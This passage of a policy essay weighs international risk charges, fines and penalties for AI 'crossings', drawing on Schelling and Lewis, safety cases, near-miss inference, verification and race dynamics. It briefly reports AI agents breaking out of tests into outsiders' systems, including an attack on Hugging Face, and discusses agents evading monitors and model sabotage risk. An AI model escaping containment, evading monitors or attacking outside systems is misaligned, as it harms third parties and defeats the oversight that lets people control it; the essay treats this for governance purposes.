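Schelling suggests that exposing an opponent to a 1% weekly risk of disaster is somewhat like doing 1% of that damage to them every week, though he says the comparison should be taken loosely. By this reasoning, a country that allows lean development in the running example does something similar to imposing a $10 billion loss on other countries each round. Those countries have grounds to respond before any crossing happens, and because risk comes in degrees, they can respond in proportion to it.

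Creating a risk is also something a state does. Schelling insists that a government cannot raise the risk of war from 2% to 7% by announcing it. It has to act in ways that make everyone less sure the war can be kept under control. Similarly, the risk of an AI crossing rises when a government tolerates lean development and falls when it requires more care. Other governments can object to a decision to tolerate lean development without showing that anyone wanted a crossing.

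Schelling also advises against threatening certain war when an adversary acts through satellites or agents it cannot fully control, because the adversary may be unable to stop what it has started. A more moderate threat may still deter whatever remains within its control. A government with private AI developers is in a similar position to this adversary. It can set legal containment requirements but can't control whether an agent escapes from a test.

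Getting away with a risk also doesn't show that the risk was small. Schelling compares a state that provokes a crisis without causing a war to someone who survives one play of Russian roulette. In the running example, a state that allows lean development has an 82% chance of completing ten rounds without a crossing, compared with 98% for a careful state, so ten rounds without a crossing are weak evidence of care.

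The analogy also fails because Schelling's threatener creates the risk in order to change the target's behavior, whereas under a practice penalty the penalized state creates it. In his example of two people in a boat, a practice penalty would be like charging the person who rocks the boat. If other countries rocked it themselves, for instance by provoking naval incidents until the state improved its safety rules, they would add a risk of war to the risk of a crossing. A risk charge avoids the added risk of war because it is a small and certain penalty.

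The motives also differ. A state engaged in brinkmanship wants its opponent to notice the risk, while a careless state takes the risk as a by-product of saving money or moving fast and would usually prefer that nobody noticed. Other governments can easily see a blockade, but they can't see an unmonitored test without some form of inspection. A careless state gains nothing from the risk itself, however, so it would have no reason to refuse to contain its agents if doing so were as cheap and fast as the way it runs them now.

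Timing also counts against practice penalties. Schelling distinguishes between threats that keep an opponent from starting something and threats that make it act or stop, which scholars call compellence. A compellent threat often means punishing the opponent until it complies, because otherwise nothing changes. A charge on practices already under way, due every round until they improve, has this form. Pauly and McDermott note that scholars widely regard compellence as harder than deterrence. The charge would work more like deterrence for states that had not yet begun advanced AI development and could foresee the penalty for carelessness.

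### Chance and human choice

Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling's theory leaves out people. An accident such as a plane collision or a false alarm cannot start a nuclear war by itself, they say, because a leader still has to decide to launch. They replace the smooth slope with a series of ledges. A climber who falls lands on the next ledge, perhaps injured, and can still choose whether to go further down. The danger comes from accidents, from leaders losing control of themselves, and from other people acting without the leader's consent. Anger makes people take more risks and overrate their chances of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. An opponent who knows this may believe a threat that no rational leader would carry out.

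*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) summarizes this argument and includes replies from three scholars. Marika Landau-Wells largely agrees with the argument, but stresses that a threat works only through what its target believes, so a leader's possible reasons to launch make no difference if the other side can't imagine them. Landau-Wells also considers Schelling's psychology too weak to build on, and counts at least eight analogies in his account of brinkmanship, including one about drivers of wide American cars on narrow European streets.

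Joshua Rovner doubts that such threats achieve much. He argues that leaders tend to overestimate how united their adversaries are and how firmly those adversaries control their forces, so leaders may not believe an adversary could blunder into war. He adds that no crisis in eight decades has led to nuclear war, perhaps because leaders are afraid of the weapons.

Janice Gross Stein's reply is about Ukraine, where Russia made veiled nuclear threats and the United States increased its military support step by step, checking the Russian response each time. Stein warns that repeated success can make leaders overconfident. They don't know at what point the adversary would escalate, and the adversary may not know either. In their answer to the group, Pauly and McDermott concede that the net effect of psychology on coercion is still unclear, and that arguing through Schelling's analogies may have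 limited them.

Their criticism is weaker for AI crossings. After an accident in a nuclear crisis, a leader still has to decide whether to launch, whereas AI agents can do the damage before any official decides anything. Nobody had to authorize the attack on Hugging Face. People made their choices earlier, when OpenAI let the test continue despite an alert and later restarted it. An AI crossing is therefore closer to Schelling's roulette box than a nuclear crisis is, and a penalty has to influence the choices people make before the outcome is left to chance.

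Governments may use the element of chance as an excuse. Jacques Hymans, who introduces the exchange, recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the German chancellor gave up trying to control events before war broke out in 1914, rather than losing control of them. Trachtenberg also held that talk of events running out of control helps politicians avoid responsibility. A government that never required its developers to monitor their agents could likewise say truthfully that nobody chose the crossing, but it did choose to leave monitoring to the companies.

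After a crossing, other governments would decide on the penalty while angry and perhaps poorly informed. If they overestimated the responsible government's control over its companies, they might mistake an accident for an attack. Assessors could set a risk charge in calmer conditions. But anger can also make a threat more credible. Hymans and colleagues include Pauly and McDermott's claim that the desire for revenge helps keep nuclear deterrence stable. A state might similarly expect the victims of a terrible crossing to punish it even if doing so greatly harmed them, whereas few people would feel that strongly about a badly isolated server.

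### When a state uses its own recklessness as leverage

A state could also use AI itself for brinkmanship. Suppose a government lets its developers run dangerous agents with little containment and offers to stop once it gets access to advanced chips. It has deliberately created a shared risk, since a crossing might hurt its own people too. McDermott (2026) warns that new weapons, including those that use AI, increase time pressure and the danger of misperception between nuclear powers, which would make such a strategy harder to control.

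A risk charge would handle this case badly. If the government expected concessions worth more than 6, it would pay the charge and continue with lean development, as it would for any other advantage of that size. Paying might even help the government by showing how much it was prepared to lose. Granting the concessions would teach other states that unsafe development earns rewards.

The government has now chosen the risk of a crossing rather than only letting it arise through neglect, so other countries can treat its conduct as coercion and impose a much larger penalty than the risk alone would justify. If they can impose up to 100, they can go well above the ordinary charge of 10. But they would need to be fairly sure of the motive. An explicit demand for concessions in return for safety would be good evidence. Refusing free help with containment would be weaker evidence, because a state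 might refuse for fear of espionage.

In his reply in Hymans and colleagues, Rovner argues that coercion requires reassurance as well as a threat, because the target has to believe that giving in will end the danger. Leaders who pretend to be mad have trouble offering that reassurance. A government that attempted this kind of blackmail by claiming it cannot control its AI developers would have the same trouble, since it could hardly promise that they would behave once the chips arrived.

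### Punishment as a lottery

Lewis begins with two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy and try equally hard to kill. Dee hits and the state executes him for murder, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. The men were equally wicked and put their victims in equal danger, and neither could choose whether his shot would succeed. Lewis wonders how it can be just to punish them so differently.

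Lewis suggests that both men receive the same punishment, a lottery. He starts with an open version, in which everyone convicted of attempted murder, successful or not, draws straws to decide whether he is executed. The risk matches the one he imposed on his victim, so a man whose victim had an 80% chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones. Lewis then changes the procedure one step at a time. Officials could draw the straws before the trial and either keep the result secret or announce it. They could give the winners a short prison sentence, so that people still took the trial seriously. They could replace the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and execute the criminal if the stand-in victim died. Finally, they could let the original crime serve as its own re-enactment. The criminal is then executed if his victim died and otherwise serves a short sentence, which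 is how Dee and Dum were punished.

Lewis claims that none of these steps makes a significant difference to justice, so the existing practice is exactly as just as drawing straws. He leaves open whether drawing straws is just. Its defenders can say that everyone who imposed the same risk faces the same odds, and that people accept lotteries for assigning other burdens that cannot easily be divided. The objection is that some of the guilty die while others who are equally guilty go free. Lewis thinks the defenders have the better arguments, but he still suspects that the lottery is unjust and admits that he does not understand why.

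A crossing penalty puts states into a lottery of this kind. Suppose half of states are careful and half allow lean development. One would expect 2 crossings in 1,000 rounds of careful development and 20 in 1,000 rounds of lean development. About 1 in 11 punished states would therefore be careful, and 98% of lean developers would go unpunished in any one round. A state's chance of punishment is proportional to the risk it takes, as Lewis's lottery requires, but the results look arbitrary.

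Punishing careful states is harder to defend than anything in Lewis's example, where everyone in the lottery has knowingly and wrongfully endangered someone. If careful development is all that others can reasonably ask, a careful state has done nothing wrong, yet it still faces a 0.2% chance of ruinous punishment. The problem gets worse as safety practices spread. If nine states in ten are careful, nearly half of the states punished will be careful ones (18 out of 38). Governments could exempt careful states, but they would then have to judge practices anyway, and nearly all lean developers would still go unpunished.

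Repetition evens out some of the luck. Over fifty rounds, a lean developer has a 64% chance of at least one crossing, and a careful one has just under 10%. More than a third of lean developers would still have gone unpunished, and the world would have suffered many crossings in the meantime.

The usual justification for a lottery, that the burden cannot be divided, is also weaker here. An army that needs only some of the eligible men for long service draws lots because it cannot split that service among all of them. But a penalty of 500 on one lean developer in fifty can easily be replaced by a charge of 10 on all fifty. The lottery would still make sense if dividing the burden were very expensive, which it might be, because someone would have to find out how much risk each state was taking.

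### Why outcomes might still count

Lewis thinks the main practical advantage of making punishment depend on whether the victim dies is that officials don't have to estimate the risk. A court that drew straws would have to determine whether the victim's risk was 80% or 40%, and whether "risk" means the objective chance, what the criminal believed, or what the criminal had reason to believe. When the punishment depends on the death itself, the criminal's risk automatically matches the victim's. Likewise, a crossing penalty exposes a state to a probability of punishment equal to *p* even if nobody knows *p*, provided that others can trace the crossing and carry out the penalty.

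A risk charge is not automatically accurate in this way, and errors in it would also be unfair. If assessors mistook one careful state in ten for a lean developer, such mistakes would be fifty times as common as crossings by careful states. But each mistake would cost the state an extra 9, compared with 500 for a crossing penalty equal to the harm, and the state could appeal and get its money back. Many small, correctable errors seem preferable to a rare and ruinous one, though a regime that made mistakes this often might lose its members' trust.

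Success is also evidence of effort, since a criminal who tries harder is more likely to succeed. Punishing success is therefore a crude way of punishing effort, and Lewis finds it much too crude. He notes that if older criminals tended to try harder than younger ones, courts could by the same logic punish people for their age. In the running example, a crossing is stronger evidence than this suggests. It raises the probability that a state allowed lean development from 50% to 91%, which is a good reason to send in inspectors and reconsider the state's charge. A round without a crossing lowers the probability only to about 49.5%, so a quiet year is a poor reason to leave a state alone.

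Some common defenses of punishing outcomes do not suit AI development. One is that punishment only has to cancel the criminal's gain, and a failed crime brings none. But a lean developer saves its $3 billion whether or not a crossing happens. Another is that a criminal who has failed once needs a reason not to try again. Lewis replies that courts can punish each attempt, and a risk charge similarly applies in every round.

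Public anger is a more serious consideration. Lewis imagines gods who will harm everyone unless they see the guilty punished for shedding innocent blood, and notes that the same may sometimes be true of the public or the victim's family. He regards this as a reason of prudence that does not make the punishment just. But an international agreement has to be prudent as well as just. Countries that had just lost $500 billion would probably not accept that the state responsible owed only its usual charge of $1 billion.

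Finally, causing harm may be a separate wrong from risking it. Course notes from Pomona College record two students' interest in the idea that a successful criminal commits a different crime from an unsuccessful one. The notes compare a driver's relief at narrowly missing someone with how terrible the driver would feel after hitting them. Lewis agrees that Dee violated his victim's right not to be harmed, while Dum violated only a right not to be endangered. But he holds that the two men acted alike and that the difference lies in what their acts caused.

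That reply works well for punishment but less well for compensation. People abroad who lose their savings or hospitals in a crossing have a claim to help no matter how careful the responsible state was, and compensating them need not imply that the state deserved blame.

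## Judging the probability of a crossing from safety practices

In the running example, assessors know that lean development has a 2% chance of a crossing and careful development a 0.2% chance. Real assessors would have to infer such figures from how developers work.

### What an assessor would look at

An AI system causes a crossing only if it is capable of the forbidden act and attempts it, the attempt gets past containment, and people fail to stop it in time. Each safety practice affects one or more of these conditions.

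Tests for dangerous capabilities show whether a model could do serious harm if it tried. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what companies' own policies contain, including a timetable for such tests and an intention to run them in a way that does not underestimate the model's abilities. An assessor would check both, because a developer will miss models it uses internally if it tests only its finished products, and will find few of a model's abilities if it makes a half-hearted effort to draw them out.

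The assessor would examine containment by checking whether agents in a test can reach the internet or each other, and ideally by paying someone to try to break out. For monitoring, the assessor would look at the share of agent activity that the monitors cover, how long it takes for a person to see an alert, and the share of planted misconduct that the monitors catch. The assessor would also examine how secure the model weights, the numbers that training produces, are against theft. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a theft exposes other countries to crossings that neither the developer nor its government could stop.

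Some safety practices depend mainly on what people do. METR's list includes commitments to halt deployment or development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards against them are ready. An assessor would want to know who has the authority to order a halt, what evidence they would need, and whether anyone has ever ordered one. Incident reporting also matters because a warning does no good until it reaches someone with the authority to act.

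The pace of AI development affects all the other practices, because containment that holds one model may fail against the next. Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes that developers tell the federal government confidentially each quarter how far they have automated their own research, and report any material change within four business days. Assessors could use these disclosures to judge how soon a rating will be out of date.

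Since the penalty falls on a state, the assessor would finally have to combine the ratings of all the state's developers. If the probabilities in the running example applied to individual developers, a state with four careful developers and one lean one would have about a 2.8% chance of a crossing per round. The lean developer would account for most of that chance, so a good average rating would not show that the state's risk was low.

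### Scoring practices against a standard

The simplest method is a scored checklist. Experts list the practices they expect and describe poor, adequate and good performance on each. Assessors gather evidence from documents, interviews and their own tests, score each practice, and combine the scores into a grade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies roughly this way, relying mainly on published material and a questionnaire. In its July 2025 index, the best overall grade among seven companies was a C+.

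Nobody can tell from a grade of C+ whether a crossing has a 2% or a 0.2% chance of happening. To base a risk charge on grades, assessors would have to assign a probability to each grade, and at present they could only do so by judgment.

They could not simply adopt the companies' own standards, because these differ too much. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of Meta, whose framework requires safeguards only when a model has every capability that a dangerous scenario needs. OpenAI or Anthropic may act on partial signs. Companies could therefore treat similar models differently.

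The standard also should not simply follow common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. Three major AI developers have disclosed that their models broke into outsiders' systems during tests, so a standard based on common practice in early 2026 might have allowed poor containment.

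Assessors can probably judge fairly accurately what they can observe, such as whether monitors were running on a particular test. But no one knows how well a good score predicts a low probability of a crossing. A developer can also satisfy the wording of a standard without reducing the risk. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance because the system encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts. They recommend that developers document how they dealt with safety problems, including the trade-offs they accepted and why. Unannounced inspections would make it harder for developers to stage good practices for the assessors.

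### Safety cases with a numerical estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Operators in nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long written them for their regulators. An AI developer would list the paths that could lead to a crossing, break each path into steps, present evidence about each step, and estimate the chance that each safeguard fails. Multiplying the chances along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding the probabilities of all the paths gives an estimate of *p*. The assessor would then look for flaws in the argument and correct the figures.

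Suppose that in one round of lean development, an agent has a 20% chance of making a serious attempt at a forbidden act. The attempt then has a 50% chance of getting past containment, and the staff have a 20% chance of failing to stop it in time. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of a crossing. Careful development might leave the chance of an attempt at 20% but reduce the other two figures to 10% each, which gives 0.2%. An assessor who doubts the containment figure can test it by trying to break out.

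A single optimistic assumption can make the estimate much too low. If the developer persuades the assessor that lean monitoring misses only 5% of escapes instead of 20%, the estimate for lean development falls from 2% to 0.5%. Safeguards may also fail together, since an agent clever enough to escape its test environment may be good at evading monitors. If the careful developer's monitors miss half of escapes rather than a tenth, the true probability is 1%, five times the estimate.

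Nuclear power offers a rough check on this kind of calculation. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of severe core damage at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year of operation. By the end of 2011, at least five power reactors had melted down in some 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or about 1 per 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison is partly unfair, because the study covered American designs and one of the five reactors was at Chernobyl. But the study's engineers understood the physics and had records of how often pumps and valves fail, while assessors of AI have nothing comparable.

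The closest AI developers have come to such a case may be Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by one of its own models, which METR reviewed. Anthropic gave METR unpublished evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. A risk charge would require a number. "Very low" could mean 0.2% or 2%, and in the running example the charges for those two probabilities differ by $9 billion.

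Experts' estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI leads to a civilization-scale catastrophe. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. These forecasts cover the whole future of AI. Estimates for one developer's next round might differ less, but there is little reason to expect them to agree closely.

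Scher and colleagues' deeper objection is that nobody, including regulators or an international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, a safety case for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, could not include a sound estimate of the chance that the system attempts something terrible, so governments should forbid its development instead of charging for the risk. The objection has less force for weaker agents, because good containment and monitoring may stop them when they misbehave.

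Developers could make a safety case look stronger than it is by leaving out unfavorable scenarios or finding a sympathetic reviewer. They would be strongly tempted to do so, because each tenth of a percentage point in the estimate would change the state's charge by $500 million. Assessors chosen and paid by an international body would be harder to influence than reviewers whom the developer selects.

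### Inference from near misses

Assessors could also estimate the probability of a crossing from a state's near misses. They would count the near misses, investigate how close each came to disaster, estimate what share of similar incidents would end in a crossing, and multiply that share by the rate of near misses. Suppose, as before, that near misses are twenty times as frequent as crossings. A state with four near misses in ten rounds has a rate of 40% per round, and dividing by twenty gives an estimated 2% chance of a crossing per round.

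Assessors can detect carelessness much sooner from near misses than from crossings. If a state is initially equally likely to be careful or lean, five rounds without a crossing lower the probability that it is lean only slightly, from 50% to about 48%. Five rounds without a near miss lower it to about 9%, if assessors learn of every near miss.

The estimate of *p* is less reliable. By luck alone, about one lean state in six would have no more than two near misses in ten rounds, and assessors would then put its probability of a crossing at 1% or less. The ratio of near misses to crossings is a bigger problem, because nobody can measure it until there have been many crossings. If assessors thought the ratio was eighty to one, they would rate the state with four near misses at 0.5% instead of 2%. Detailed investigations could help, and in July 2026 METR set out the questions that outsiders should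 answer after an incident and the access they might need. But assessors may learn little about more capable agents from incidents with last year's.

A state can make its safety record look better by hiding near misses, and a developer can do the same by not looking for them. Suppose careful developers have near misses in 4% of rounds and notice 90% of them, while lean developers, with few monitors running, have near misses in 40% of rounds and notice only 9% of them. Both would record near misses in 3.6% of rounds. Assessors would have to judge how well a developer monitors for near misses before they could interpret its count.

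No study seems to link AI developers' safety practices to measured rates of incidents. Developers disclose some incidents, but calculating a rate also requires the number of comparable tests that passed without trouble. OpenAI's estimate of how much its usual controls would have helped is useful evidence, but it comes from one company's test of its own models. Waiting for crossings would be a terrible way to get better data. It would also be slow, since even 100 rounds of lean development would have a 13% chance of producing no crossings.

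### What errors do to a charge and to a fine

A single mistake in a safety case, or in the ratio of near misses to crossings, could lead assessors to put the probability of a crossing under lean development at 0.5%. The charge for lean development would then be $2.5 billion instead of $10 billion. Careful development would still carry a charge of $1 billion, so choosing it would save a government only $1.5 billion in charges while adding $3 billion to the cost of care. The government would therefore choose lean development.

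| Rating of careful / lean development | Charge | Government's total cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% / 2% (correct) | 1 / 10 | 4 / 10 | Careful |
| 0.2% / 0.5% | 1 / 2.5 | 4 / 2.5 | Lean |
| 0.1% / 1% | 0.5 / 5 | 3.5 / 5 | Careful |
| 1.5% / 2% | 7.5 / 10 | 10.5 / 10 | Lean |

The government has a reason to be careful only if assessors' probability ratings for lean and careful development differ by more than 0.6 percentage points. It still has that reason if assessors halve both probabilities, but not if they rate lean development correctly and give careful developers too little credit, even though their average error may be no larger in the second case.

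Random errors do less damage than predictable ones. If assessors were equally likely to rate lean development at 0.5% or 3.5%, its average charge would still be 10, and a government that could not foresee the error would face the right incentive on average. But if developers learn which practices assessors rate as safer than they are, they will adopt those practices. The ratings could therefore become less accurate once penalties depend on them, so a successful trial without penalties would be only limited evidence that the ratings would stay accurate with them.

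A fine for falling below a standard requires much less of assessors, because they do not need to know whether lean development is two or ten times as dangerous as careful development. An assessor who puts the probability of a crossing at 0.2% for careful development and 0.5% for lean development has badly underestimated the danger but has still ranked the two correctly. If careful development meets the standard and lean development does not, a fine of 20 on lean development would make it far more expensive than careful development.

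A fine can also work when assessors sort some states wrongly. Suppose they catch 60% of lean states and wrongly fine 10% of careful ones. With a fine of 20, lean development has an expected cost of 12, while careful development costs 5, including an expected 2 in mistaken fines. The fine multiplied by the difference between the two rates has to exceed 3, the extra cost of developing carefully. Sorting will be hardest for states close to the standard, where a small disagreement about the evidence could decide whether a state owes the full fine or nothing.

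Governments could combine the two approaches by attaching a fixed charge to each grade, such as 1 for the careful grade and 10 for the lean one. Negotiators would set the charges beforehand, so assessors would only have to assign grades. However, developers would have little reason to improve within a grade, and the charges would need revision as AI became more capable.

The risk of deliberate bias strengthens the case for simple standards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that a domestic scheme built on risk assessment would be less robust to government malice or incompetence because such assessment is subjective. This problem would be worse between rival states. An American assessor could raise the estimated probability of a crossing by a Chinese developer from 0.5% to 2% without saying anything provably false, and a Chinese assessor could do the same to an American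 developer. It would be harder to lie about whether a developer met a simple standard, such as having no route from a server to the internet.

### Getting inside the companies

Whichever method they use, assessors need evidence that developers do not normally publish. Embedded evaluators would have it because their access would be similar to an employee's. Amodei wants them to report incidents, verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and in November Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators. He also proposed including them in legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the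 speed of development.

Anthropic's arrangement is still voluntary, and evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to issue a rating that would cost its government billions. Evaluators could also become targets for spies. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but evaluators with access to several leading companies would be far more valuable targets.

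The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, takes a looser approach. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of oversight. The first is internal controls on its models, including controls to keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator would check them again. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

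*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

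The auditors will assess whether a company's controls operate as intended, not whether the controls are good enough. A company that intends to monitor only its commercial products could do so perfectly while leaving its research models unmonitored. The Accord would provide better evidence for a practice penalty if the auditors worked to a common standard and sent their findings to someone other than the company's board. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

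Auditors will themselves need supervision. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is not yet a reliable way to independently verify leading companies' claims about safety and security. According to Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI auditing*, they recommend an accreditation system and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the body that oversees auditors of American public companies. They also see a shortage of audit capacity as an obstacle, so even a government that wanted all its developers audited might have to wait.

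The American government does some testing of its own. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported agreements in May to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government had not published its framework for evaluating models. Secrecy may stop developers from preparing for the tests, but it also prevents other governments from judging whether a passing result is good evidence of safety.

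### What rival states could verify about each other

States can verify how much computing a rival's developers do more easily than how carefully they work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it for the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues base their proposed agreement on this. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would track new AI chips through the supply chain and look for existing chips with the help of intelligence agencies, records of power use, inspections and whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

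Governments could learn a good deal from that system about the pace of development, but much less about containment or who may stop a test. Two developers with the same number of chips could present very different risks. Scher and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to halt progress toward superintelligence and do not think anyone can yet develop it carefully. Governments that want to distinguish careful from lean development would need inspectors to examine more than the chips.

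Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Rules about process suit a penalty for unsafe practices better than a cap on computing power does, because a state can comply by taking more care. But these rules also require more intrusive inspection, which rival states would have to accept from each other.

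Some technical tools could reduce the intrusion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) discusses running evaluations in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can prove what code they ran. Both sides would approve the test code beforehand, and a rival could then confirm that a developer had tested the same model it was training or using. This would help verify tests for dangerous capabilities, but not how staff act after an alert.

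Opinions differ on how soon such tools will be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, in some cases with existing hardware and in others after major investment. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more cautious about quick methods. It proposes demanding targets for checking how a rival uses its chips, such as wiping memory every few minutes, but its author knows of no prototype that meets them.

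AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states don't need to wait because they could put human inspectors inside each other's companies. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access, and a version of the essay on LessWrong, an online forum, adds that they could read corporate communications, work logs and code. Inspectors with this access could judge nearly every practice on an assessor's list. They could also learn how to build a rival's models, so even a careful state might refuse to let them in.

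Assessors from neutral countries could keep the details confidential and release only their conclusion. Confidentiality is also easier to keep with a fine than with a risk charge, because a pass or a fail reveals little about how a company builds its models. A dispute over a risk charge would be harder to settle without disclosing the safety case behind it, including the weak points of each safeguard.

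### Penalties and candor

Assessors depend on developers and states to report incidents, but penalties discourage reporting. Suppose assessors think a state is equally likely to be careful or lean and set its charge at the average of $5.5 billion. If the state reports a near miss, the probability that it is lean rises to 91%, and an updated charge would be about $9.2 billion. Reporting would therefore cost the state $3.7 billion in the next round, which is more than careful development costs.

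Other countries could respond by penalizing concealment. If they had a 20% chance of discovering a hidden near miss, and would then also raise the charge, an additional penalty of about 15 would make a government better off reporting it, and they can impose up to 100. But a government can report only what it knows, so it would also need to require its developers to tell it about incidents. Such a requirement can miss important cases. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that an incident without physical damage can fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has tried to close part of this gap with guidelines that include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its infrastructure.

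American aviation protects people who report safety problems. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send reports to a program run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally may not use the reports as evidence against the people who file them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. It can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

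An AI agreement could similarly send near-miss reports to a separate body and forbid assessors from raising a state's charge because of a report. If an inspection later found the unsafe practice behind the incident, assessors would still charge the state for that practice. Pooled reports would also help assessors estimate how many near misses occur per crossing. However, anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but so few countries have leading AI developers that removing a country's name from a report might not conceal which country it came from. States would therefore have to rely mainly on the promise that a report won't be used to raise their charge.

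During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China took a first step toward reporting to each other by agreeing on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* notes that officials had earlier discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentence on the channel from each government's announcement, and neither sentence defines an incident or creates a duty to report one. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, called the Chinese statement on the summit "light on details."

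The channel would be most valuable during an incident. If American AI agents were spreading through Chinese networks, an early call could help China contain them, but American officials might delay the call if it would also start a case against their country. The two governments could agree never to use a prompt warning as evidence for a penalty, and to treat failure to warn as itself an unsafe practice.

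## Why race pressure raises the penalty needed

So far, the government in the running example has only had to weigh care against money. When a rival is developing the same technology, a state that takes care may also lose its lead. Race pressure is the incentive to take less care because a rival may gain a lasting advantage by moving faster. It can make a risk charge too small even if assessors estimate the risk perfectly.

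### Two rivals with the same choice

Suppose two states each choose between careful and lean development. Careful development still costs $3 billion more, and all amounts below are in billions of dollars. The harm from a crossing now falls on the other state, so each state bears an expected harm of 10 if its rival is lean and 1 if its rival is careful. Lean development is also faster, so a state that chooses it while its rival is careful gains an advantage worth 8, and its rival loses 8. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. The table shows the result for one of the two states.

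| Choices | No charge | Risk charge (careful 1, lean 10) | Higher charge (careful 1, lean 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Only this state lean | 7 | −3 | −6 |
| Only the rival lean | −21 | −22 | −22 |
| Both lean | −10 | −20 | −23 |

With no charge, a state facing a careful rival gets 7 from lean development and −4 from careful development. Facing a lean rival, it gets −10 from lean development and −21 from careful development. In both cases it does better by 11 with lean development, because it saves 3 on care and wins, or avoids losing, another 8. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose lean development and get −10, although each would get −4 if both were careful.

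The risk charge is 9 higher for lean development than for careful development, so a state still gains 2 by staying lean. Both states therefore stay lean, and each pays the charge of 10. If the charges differ by 12, as in the last column, careful development is better by 1 whatever the rival does.

The risk charge falls short because it covers only the expected harm from crossings. A lean developer also takes 8 from its rival, so the rival loses 17 in total. The 8 in this example only changes hands, whereas the ordinary competition between companies that nobody taxes usually benefits customers. If faster development also brought the world something valuable, such as earlier medical treatments, there would be less reason to raise the charge above 9.

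Who receives the money does not affect the states' choices, as long as no state gets its own payment back. The two states could even pay each other. If both were careful, their payments of 1 would cancel out and each would end up with −4.

Race pressure also raises the other penalties needed. A crossing penalty had to exceed 167 without a rival, but now has to exceed 611, which is more than the harm a crossing would do and six times what other countries can impose. A fine for lean development has to exceed 11 instead of 3. With the maximum fine of 100, inspectors need a more than 11% chance of detecting lean development, up from 3%. If they catch 60% of lean states but wrongly fine 10% of careful ones, the fine has to exceed 22, so a fine of 20 is no longer enough.

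### When rivals give up care

In practice nobody knows whether the advantage is worth 8 or 80. Researchers have built formal models of technology races to work out when rivals have most reason to cut corners.

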